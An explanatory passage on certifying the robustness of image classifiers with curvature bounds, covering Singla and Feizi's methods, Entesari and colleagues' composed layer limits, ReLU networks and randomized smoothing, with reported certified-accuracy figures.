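For an ordinary four-layer network, the curvature proof gives a radius about 43 times shorter than CROWN's. When the network is trained with the penalty, the radius is 2.6 times longer than CROWN's, and accuracy on original images falls by only one percentage point. Curvature proofs are therefore practical mainly for networks trained to keep the proven limit on curvature small.

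One can also bound the curvature only within a ball around the image. Singla and Feizi start with the radius they already certified, compute a new bound on M inside that ball, and use it to certify a longer radius. They repeat this five times. In an ordinarily trained two-layer network, the average radius rose from 0.50 to 0.58. In deeper networks, a simple version of this method did not improve results significantly.

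### Larger networks

Entesari and colleagues build the limit one layer at a time. For functions of one variable, the second derivative of f(g(x)) is f′·g″ + f″·(g′)². The same pattern holds for layers with many neurons. If L limits the slope of a function and M limits how fast its gradient changes, then in the ℓ2 norm

M of the combination ≤ L_f·M_g + M_f·L_g².

Applying this repeatedly gives a limit for the whole network, including convolutional and residual layers. The limit does not require second derivatives to exist everywhere, so it also covers exponential linear units, whose second derivative jumps at zero.

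Large slopes make this limit loose because they multiply from layer to layer. Entesari and colleagues reduce this problem in some networks with layers that never stretch distances, so every L is at most 1 and the network's limit is the sum of its layers' limits. They also compute a limit that compares the gradient elsewhere only with the gradient at x, which is all the margin bound requires. The analogous limit on slope shows how much this can help. The slope of tanh reaches 1, but no straight line from the point at 2 to another point on the curve is steeper than 0.582.

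The similar bound in *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* also depends on the layer widths. The paper omits this factor from its main statement because its goal is only to minimize curvature during training, but a proof of a certified radius would have to include it.

The composed limits work on larger networks than Singla and Feizi's limits do, though the networks are still small. Entesari and colleagues trained networks with 0.7 to 4 million parameters on CIFAR-10. The largest, with six fully connected layers, classified 62.1% of test images correctly. They certified 52.1% of the images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14 and 29.2% at 0.42. A method that limits only the slope certified 42.7% and 12.6% on a network of the same design. When they trained without the penalty, they certified no images at either radius. The penalty hardly affected this network's accuracy, but it lowered a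 convolutional network's accuracy from 80.0% to 61.2%.

The paper also bounds the robust accuracy of another six-layer network. At a radius of 0.14, it certified 47.16% of the test images, and accuracy under a PGD attack was 48.46%. The true robust accuracy must lie between these two figures, which leaves only 1.3% of the images undecided. The paper's own upper bound is higher, at 49.74%, because it counts as vulnerable only the 645 images for which the curvature limit proves that an adversarial example exists. A successful PGD attack also proves this by finding an adversarial example, and PGD succeeded on 773 correctly classified images.

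### ReLU networks

These limits do not apply to ReLU networks. The gradient of a ReLU network jumps at every crease, and two points on opposite sides of a crease can be arbitrarily close, so no finite M works for every pair of points. Replacing each ReLU with a softplus of sharpness β makes M finite, but the second derivative of the softplus reaches β/4, so the limit becomes useless as β grows and the softplus approaches a ReLU.

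For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Singla and Feizi use parabolas instead. They choose a radius ρ around the image, calculate the range of inputs each ReLU can receive within that radius, and enclose the ReLU between two parabolas over that range. Adding these up gives a quadratic lower bound on the logit gap within the radius, and an efficient algorithm can find the distance from the image to the nearest zero of this bound. If the distance is at least ρ, the whole radius is certified and one can try a larger ρ; otherwise, one tries a smaller ρ. The paper prints this rule backwards. On a network with 1,024 hidden units, the average certified radius was 0.59, compared with 0.50 for a version of CROWN.

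Randomized smoothing avoids the problem by changing the classifier. It adds normally distributed noise to the input many times and averages the network's decisions. Singla and Feizi prove for two classes that if the noise has standard deviation s, the Hessian eigenvalues of this average lie between −1/s² and 1/s², even if the original network uses ReLUs. Because the average has to be estimated, the resulting radius holds only with high probability. They used 100,000 noisy copies of each image and allowed a failure probability of 0.1%. The radius also applies to the averaged classifier, not to the network that produced the linear estimate.
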